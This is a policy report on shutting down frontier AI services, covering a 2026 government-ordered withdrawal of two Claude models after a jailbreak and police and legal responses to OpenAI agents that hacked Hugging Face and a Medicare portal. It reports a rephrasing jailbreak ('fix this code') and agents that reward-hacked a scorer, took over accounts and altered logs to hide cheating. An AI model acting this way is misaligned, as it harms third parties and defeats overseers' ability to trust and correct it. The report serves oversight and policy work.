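The rule makes sense for research, where a false alarm leaves some expensive computers idle. It would cost much more if OpenAI applied it to a whole public service. A false alarm that took staff two hours to clear would shut the service off for 90 minutes and cost customers $7.5 million at the V used above. Ten a month would cost them $75 million. A provider could apply the rule to one agent or account instead.

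Decisions about training and release take longer and involve more senior people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside customers get it. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers for new training runs. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff.

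The on-call engineer should be able to stop a run alone, because if several people had to approve, one who couldn't be reached at night would delay everyone else. Restarting the run should need senior approval. Adding approvers is sensible before starting something dangerous, since any of them can say no. OpenAI says its new procedures make clearer who can stop and restart a run, but it hasn't named them in its public account.

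### Too late, or to no purpose

Many outsiders expect providers to stop too late, and the June alert supports them. So does a case in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. In 2025 the company had also changed its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, told The Verge that drugs, aircraft and even restaurants face tighter oversight than AI, according to eWeek.

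Others argue that stopping alone achieves nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says a company that slows down voluntarily worsens its position in the race. Moës thinks OpenAI could lose its place to Anthropic, so any pause has to cover the whole industry. According to 80,000 Hours, a month's pause today puts rivals about a month ahead, but if AI could do all the work of AI research, a rival might make several months' progress in that time. Amodei calls a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

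The competition argument is strongest for long pauses in training and much weaker for switching off a service that criminals or a rogue agent are using. A two-day shutdown wouldn't erase a provider's technical lead, and it would end whatever harm depended on that provider's model, even if every rival stayed open. Events in 2026 also suggest that companies can survive longer delays. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and still raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut.

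The argument that providers stop too late applies to short shutdowns as well as long pauses, because it depends on who bears the harm. A pause also doesn't solve the underlying problem. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Verge that "pacing buys time, not safety" and that a company can't improvise a strategy during a crisis.

### Joint pauses, protected reports and insurance

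If every leading company paused at once, none would fall behind the others. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter urging governments and companies to pace frontier development together. They acknowledged that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for this, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pacing should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

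Competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause, since rivals that agree to withhold products may look like a cartel. thezvi suggests that Anthropic could hold back its stronger models while OpenAI is being cautious, without announcing or promising anything. An unannounced pause is legally safer, but rivals can't rely on it. A law requiring the pause would remove the problem. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

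A joint pause in training wouldn't stop the misuse of models already on sale. To stop that misuse, companies need to warn one another and the authorities quickly, and they are less likely to do so if prosecutors will use the warnings against them. A law could prevent officials from using a quick report as evidence against the company that made it. Victims would still need to be able to sue over the harm itself, or a careless company could escape liability just by reporting first. Such a law would have weakened the incentive to stay silent that Florida's motion created, but it wouldn't protect a company from an order to withdraw its model.

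Insurance could cover customers' losses from a shutdown. The six-hour precautionary shutdown in the earlier example costs them $90 million, including one-off losses. If this happened once every five years, the average cost would be $18 million a year, or 0.09% of revenue for a provider earning $20 billion a year. A small surcharge could cover this and the insurer's costs and profit, an arrangement much like the shared fund that O'Brien and colleagues suggested. Insurance would give customers less reason to leave after a needless shutdown and the provider less reason to delay a necessary one.

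Insuring the provider against claims from victims of misuse is riskier. A company that no longer pays for harm has less reason to prevent it, so the insurer would have to demand good monitoring and charge more each time the provider ignored an alert. The insurer would also have little history to base its prices on. One failure could harm thousands of people at once, and the largest disasters would exceed what any insurer could pay.

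## Carrying out a shutdown and restoring service: the withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer at once. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available only to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. Anthropic switched the models off in an evening and restored public access to Fable 5 a little over 18 days later.

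### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that let developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government about the planned launch several times and that officials didn't object.

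Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

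The table gives Friday's events in US Eastern time. The times come from Axios, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and copies of official notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

| Time on 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
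| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's written order arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access |

The law firm HSF Kramer says the 90-minute deadline was part of the Commerce Department's directive, but Axios reports that it came with the phone call. Anthropic kept the models running past that deadline while it argued its case. The written order took effect immediately. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

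The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It kept Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models available.

### A cyber weapon or a routine repair

David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration on technology, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls, which they wanted to lift once Anthropic had patched the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks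 as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety.

Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

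Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the experiment. The researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

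After the order, Anthropic tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including its small Haiku 4.5.

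Fable 5's safeguards did fail, since the model complied with one wording of a request it had refused under another. The dispute is over how much that mattered, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose Moussouris as its outside reader, but the government has published no evidence as detailed. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that had caused the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

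The government's case would be stronger if it had secret information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he didn't describe the findings (S&P Global, 2026).

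Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered an order that part of the government already wanted.

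The two sides also applied different tests of danger. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic relied on the first test. In the break-even formula, its argument is that nearly all the misuse would move elsewhere, so a shutdown would prevent almost none of it. Hoefer's best argument for the second test is that nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

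That argument could justify a pause of several hours, especially since Anthropic itself had called the underlying model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. It is a much weaker justification for an 18-day pause. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had compared Fable 5's results with those of other models, and government testers could have repeated the comparison over a weekend.

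### Whether remote use is an export

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, finds no American law that clearly allowed the government to switch off a model for everyone at short notice. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as it might recall a drug. Export control was the quickest tool available, which distinguishes between foreigners and Americans.

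The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

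Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these authorities against every foreign person in the world.

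The order reached foreigners living in the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California, for example, but not US citizens or permanent residents.

The weakest step is the idea that answering a prompt "releases" the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only a reply, never the weights or source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

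The department could answer that access does give the technology away, because foreign companies can copy a model by distillation. *Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes that version.

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. But this argument would directly justify blocking only those answers. It could support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

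Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that it was "on very shaky legal ground". No court settled the question, because the customer that sued dropped its case after the government lifted the order.

### Losses to customers, defenders and allies

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lost Fable 5 on the same day. GitHub (2026) apologised and named Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as models that still worked. The State of AI, a news site, reports that sessions in progress failed with errors while new requests went to a weaker model, and that paying businesses lost access at the same time as free users.

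Most customers had a reasonable substitute in Opus 4.8. It scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 80.3% for Fable 5, according to Anthropic's launch figures as reported by Claude Marketplaces. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built much around it, and their software had worked with an older model the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year on the market would probably do far more damage.

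Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its complaint that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development". Legion called its losses "immediate, irreparable and existential". The claim of an existential threat is hard to believe, since Opus 4.8 remained available. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion withdrew its suit within days of the order's end.

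Security defenders had a stronger complaint. Anthropic had offered them Mythos 5 because it could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, so they had no equal substitute. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Moussouris had seen something similar in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

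The order may also have slowed the repair it was meant to bring about, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the two models until Lutnick exempted them on 26 June.

European politicians took the withdrawal as a warning. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system they relied on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the US government had now made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

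Christakis argues that Washington wasn't aiming at Europe, because officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, Americans included. The reporting supports him. He still thinks nationality was a poor filter, because the order barred French and British defenders but did nothing about American cybercriminals. Whatever the motive, one government's decision was enough to remove the models, so Europe's dependence is real.

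### Eighteen days to restore service

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think all current models can be jailbroken in some way, which would make that condition impossible for Anthropic to meet.

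On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible.

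By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. It blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging, and this effect showed up in Mercor's benchmark. Moussouris complained on 2 July that defenders were still being slowed down.

The block rate offers less protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Its 30-day retention rule also lets it notice a customer who keeps trying.

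The new filter was the patch the government had asked for. It interrupted programmers more often but added very little to public safety because, according to Anthropic's own tests, users could still get the blocked abilities from several other models.

### A procedure for any shutdown

Other providers can use the June case to plan a shutdown, including one they order themselves. The table separates what happened in June from what a provider should do.

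| Step | What happened in June 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Know which users can be separated | Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone | Keep an agreed list of vetted customers |
| Tell customers and offer a fallback | Notices said that the other Claude models still worked | Have customers choose and test a fallback in advance |
| Deal with agents in mid-task | Running sessions failed with errors | Send a clear signal to save work and stop |
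| Reach copies sold through cloud companies | AWS revoked access at Anthropic's request | Agree contacts and rehearse with every cloud partner |
| Keep logs as evidence | Anthropic's standing rule was to delete conversations after 30 days | Suspend deletion on the day of the shutdown |
| Check that traffic has stopped | Anthropic's public statements don't mention a check | Test every route and count the model's answers |
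| Set conditions for return | The two sides negotiated them during the shutdown | Write them down before an emergency |

A provider has to start sorting its users long before an emergency. A billing address wouldn't have been enough in June, because Legion is an American company with developers in Canada. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such data would help a provider obey another order like Lutnick's, but it would do little to identify dangerous users.

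A list of vetted organisations is more useful, and the government accepted one on 26 June. The list of 111 organisations it had approved for Mythos weeks earlier could have served the same purpose on 12 June, if both sides had still trusted it. Defenders would then not have lost the tool for two weeks. To keep that trust, a provider should get the authorities' agreement before adding names.

Anthropic's public notice came three and a half hours after the written order, and Amodei was still talking to officials during the evening. An earlier message that access might end that night would have let customers save their work and switch models. A provider that is trying to stop criminals can give less notice, because a warning would also prompt them to act faster. In either case, the provider should tell customers which models it is withdrawing, which will remain available and when to expect the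 next update.

The right fallback depends on how customers use the model. The provider can switch chat users to an older model automatically, as long as it tells them. It shouldn't switch an unattended agent without the customer's consent, because another model may handle the same instructions differently. The provider also needs enough computing power for the extra load. If the withdrawn model carried 30% of its traffic and the fallback 40%, the fallback would suddenly have to handle 75% more requests.

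Agents are the most awkward part of a sudden stop. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from one database to another when the model is withdrawn, after 6,000 have been copied. The provider can't finish the job, because the customer's software runs the tools, but it can return a "model withdrawn" error distinct from the one for a brief outage. The customer's software should then record how far the agent got and alert a person. If it treats the error as an outage, it may keep retrying, or restart the job and copy 6,000 records twice.

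A short grace period, in which the provider refuses new sessions but lets running ones continue, would also help. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 agents are in mid-task and each abrupt stop costs $200 to clean up, or $4 million in total. If ten more minutes let half of them finish, the grace period saves $2 million. It is worthwhile if the shutdown would prevent less than $12 million of harm an hour. If the provider is trying to stop a rogue agent, it should allow no grace period, or limit it to customers it has already vetted.

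Copies sold through cloud companies need the same planning. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's status page announced the suspension. That is quick for a Friday night, but an offender with accounts at both companies could keep misusing the model during such a gap. The provider and each cloud company should agree in advance who can give the instruction, how to verify it and how soon access must end. A yearly rehearsal on a little-used old model would test the arrangement.

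The provider should then stop its routine deletion of logs. Under the 30-day rule, conversations from Fable 5's first day were due for deletion by about 9 July. The shutdown ended before then, but if it had lasted two more weeks, those conversations would have been deleted while it was still under way. The logs could help show whether anyone used the jailbreak for a real attack before 12 June, which is the most important open question in the case. Since they also contain honest customers' work, the provider should seal the saved copy, limit who may search it and set a date for deleting it.

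Checking that traffic has stopped is hard because users may be able to reach a model by many routes. If a provider has 20 combinations of channel and region, and each has an independent 98% chance of closing properly, the chance that all of them close is only 67%. When Fable 5 returned, a developer testing it on Amazon Bedrock found that one route still answered that the model didn't exist, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*. In a shutdown, the same inconsistency could leave a route open. The surest check is to confirm that the computers running the model have stopped producing answers, including answers to the provider's own staff.

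The June case is a strong argument for setting the conditions for return in advance. "Fix the jailbreak" could mean blocking one method or blocking every method, so a written condition should name the test, the pass mark and the tester. For example, a provider might promise to restore a model once the known method fails in 99 of 100 fresh attempts and an outside laboratory confirms the result. The condition should also limit false positives, or the quickest way to meet it will be a filter that blocks a lot of legitimate programming.

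Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a method takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first measure, because other models could do the same. It would score high on the last, because the wording that worked was three words long and soon became public.

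With such a scale, Anthropic and the government could have argued on 12 June about the scores instead of about whether the company was being serious. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it doesn't say that these would include withdrawing the model.

Service should come back in stages, as it did in June, when approved organisations regained access first, then Anthropic's own customers and finally those of the cloud companies. A provider that orders its own shutdown can use the same sequence to test the repair. It could wait a day or two after each stage and check for the original misuse. Approved organisations should go first because they are easiest to contact if something goes wrong. If the misuse returns after the second stage, the provider can withdraw the model from the public again and leave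 the approved organisations connected.

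## Police and court action when no human offender can be found

On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by an autonomous agent, it did not know which model the agent used or which company ran that model. It had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies but had no suspect to name. The US government had known both the models and the company when it ordered the June withdrawal.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the FBI heard of it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI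 found evidence against its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

An investigator who took the case on 16 July would probably have looked for a gang or a hostile state. The agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services, one of them as a relay, so the trail from Hugging Face could have led first to an innocent person.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attack came from several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. The company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 700 agents took part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's request and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass those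 answers off as honest.

Outsiders can sometimes trace an agent that its developer has missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two other experts agreed the activity matched the agents' known behaviour. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers thought the probing went further than its report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

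### The Medicare intrusion

In an Australian case, the victim didn't know about the intrusion. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament.

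| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
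| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw |
| 24 September | The government announces the intrusion |

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the breach.

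The police could do nothing in the meantime, since the victim had nothing to report. OpenAI then waited four weeks after recording the intrusion to send the email. A duty to tell victims within a short period, such as three days, would have cut most of that delay, although it would not have made OpenAI's review faster.

### Intent and the hacking laws

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation. An AI system can't be a defendant because, as Live Science explains, it isn't a legal person. Its developer is a legal person, but may not have intended any unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter another company's network.

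METR and Redwood found that the agents had altered records of their earlier actions to hide what the scorer might count as cheating. If a human hacker had done this, a prosecutor would use the concealment to show that he knew he was doing wrong. But a court can't convict an AI agent, and proving what the agent was trying to do doesn't prove what its developer intended.

In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies behind the agents intended the hacks, and that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to them. American courts can hold a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit at work, but in those cases a person had the guilty mind, and the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee.

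Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is more optimistic about prosecution. He says the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, however, recklessly causing damage is a crime only if the access was intentional, so prosecutors would need another statute or proof that staff knew what the agents were doing.

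If a team learned that its agents were inside a stranger's network and left them running, a prosecutor could argue that the company had chosen to continue the intrusion. The staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue after the June alert, however, seem not to have understood how serious it was.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The comparison fits civil law better than criminal law. Courts have traditionally made keepers of wild animals pay for injuries even without proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose this strict liability on AI companies.

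In September 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that, given its resources, the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau couldn't punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal later changed. His approach would cover a gang that trained a model to steal, and probably a criminal who altered a lawful model. It would not cover the Hugging Face or Medicare intrusions, in which a lawful developer's models acted without a criminal's involvement.

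Patel's approach is a reasonable way to decide whom to charge, since detectives have plenty of deliberate criminals to catch, but a poor way to decide which cases to open. On 16 July nobody could have known whether the attacker's model came from a criminal, a careless company or a foreign government, so the FBI would have to trace the agent before applying Patel's test.

### Investigating and disrupting an unknown agent

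Police and private plaintiffs who don't know who is behind an agent can still seek the provider's records or act against the program that sends the agent's requests, which often runs on a rented server.

| Measure | Effect on the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order the provider to preserve records | None, but it saves evidence of each step | Investigators must know which provider to ask |
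| Search the account's records under a warrant | None at first, but may identify the operator | A stolen key leads to its rightful owner |
| Sue unnamed defendants | Can lead to seizures and reveal names | There may be no person to find |
| Seize a domain (a website's address) | Cuts the agent off from anything it needs there | The agent may switch to another address |
| Seize the server that runs the agent's program | Stops that copy and may reveal its API key | Other copies keep running |
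| Remove malicious software from victims' computers | Takes away the agent's footholds | The agent can break in again |

Under the US Stored Communications Act, investigators can make an online service provider preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court's permission to read them. They don't need to name a suspect. If they don't know which provider to ask, they could send each one a sample of the attacker's commands and ask it to search its logs. In July, that search would have flagged Hugging Face's own staff, who had submitted the attack log to commercial models for analysis. Investigators could have ruled them out by the dates, since the analysis came after the attack.

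There is little time to preserve records. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days would have deleted those from 19 June by 19 July, more than seven weeks before Services Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI could still review the case because it owned the agent and had kept the records. If the agent had belonged to a customer with zero data retention, there might have been no conversation left to preserve.

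A judge needs probable cause to believe a crime has occurred before granting a search warrant. Hugging Face could easily have shown this on 16 July, when the obvious explanation was a human criminal. It became harder after OpenAI's announcement, which suggested that no person had intended the break-in. If a break-in is a crime only when a person intended it, investigators may lose their strongest power, the search warrant, just as they learn whose computers to search. A regulator with its own right to demand records would avoid this problem.

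Lawsuits against unknown people have worked well where there were people to find. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, to make banned content. Thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. That December Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants ("John Does") in a federal court in Virginia.

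The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. ChannelE2E reports that the seizure redirected the site's traffic to Microsoft's investigators. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the court papers became public in January, members speculated about who the defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some also posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

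By late February Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries. In its proposed amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) told the court that it had traced another defendant to Austria through its investigation and through discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit obtains evidence. The stolen keys alone would have led only to Microsoft's customers.

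A lawsuit against an agent with no human operator would lose most of these benefits. The agent wouldn't fear arrest or inform on its partners, and discovery would lead to the company that had lost control of it. The plaintiff could still get a court order against the agent's websites. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York issued a default judgment that made permanent a temporary order against the unnamed operators of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

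Police and companies can also seize a criminal group's websites in bulk. In 2025 Microsoft, the US Justice Department, Europol and others seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords and had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in about two months. Microsoft is still acting against Lumma to stop its operators from rebuilding. The Hugging Face agents would have been harder to stop this way because they used ordinary public web services and kept moving between them.

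Seizing the rented server that runs an agent's program is more promising, because the server may hold the agent's API key, which would let the provider block every copy that uses it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents started on OpenAI's own computers, so seizing the right machines would have meant raiding OpenAI. Had OpenAI known, it could have stopped the agents faster itself.

Removing malicious software helps the victims more than it hinders the agent. In 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to remotely delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. Most of the servers' owners didn't know the backdoors were there. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in. An agent could exploit such a flaw again within hours, so its victims would also need the flaw fixed.

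### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP

The danger of these measures to bystanders became clear in 2014, when Microsoft seized much of the business of No-IP, a small American internet company. The numeric address of a home internet connection often changes, so No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, or hostname, that always leads to the current address. Criminals used the service to keep control of infected computers. Richard Domingues Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote at the time that the company had detected two linked families of malicious software 7.4 million times in a year. Of the infections that relied on services like No-IP, 93% used No-IP's domains.

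Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an emergency order on 19 June without telling No-IP. A week later the judge gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft said it would block about 18,400 malicious hostnames and pass all other traffic through.

Microsoft took over No-IP's domains on 30 June 2014, and its servers failed. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that the takeover disrupted nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million customer websites and devices. No-IP said Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which couldn't handle the usual billions of queries a day. Microsoft later blamed "a technical error". One man who relied on the service used cameras to check on his infirm mother.

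No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that only about 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active when Microsoft acted. She estimated that day that 4 million hostnames were offline, which would mean about 2,000 innocent hostnames went down for every active malicious one. Microsoft's own list and the later total give a ratio of about 270 to 1.

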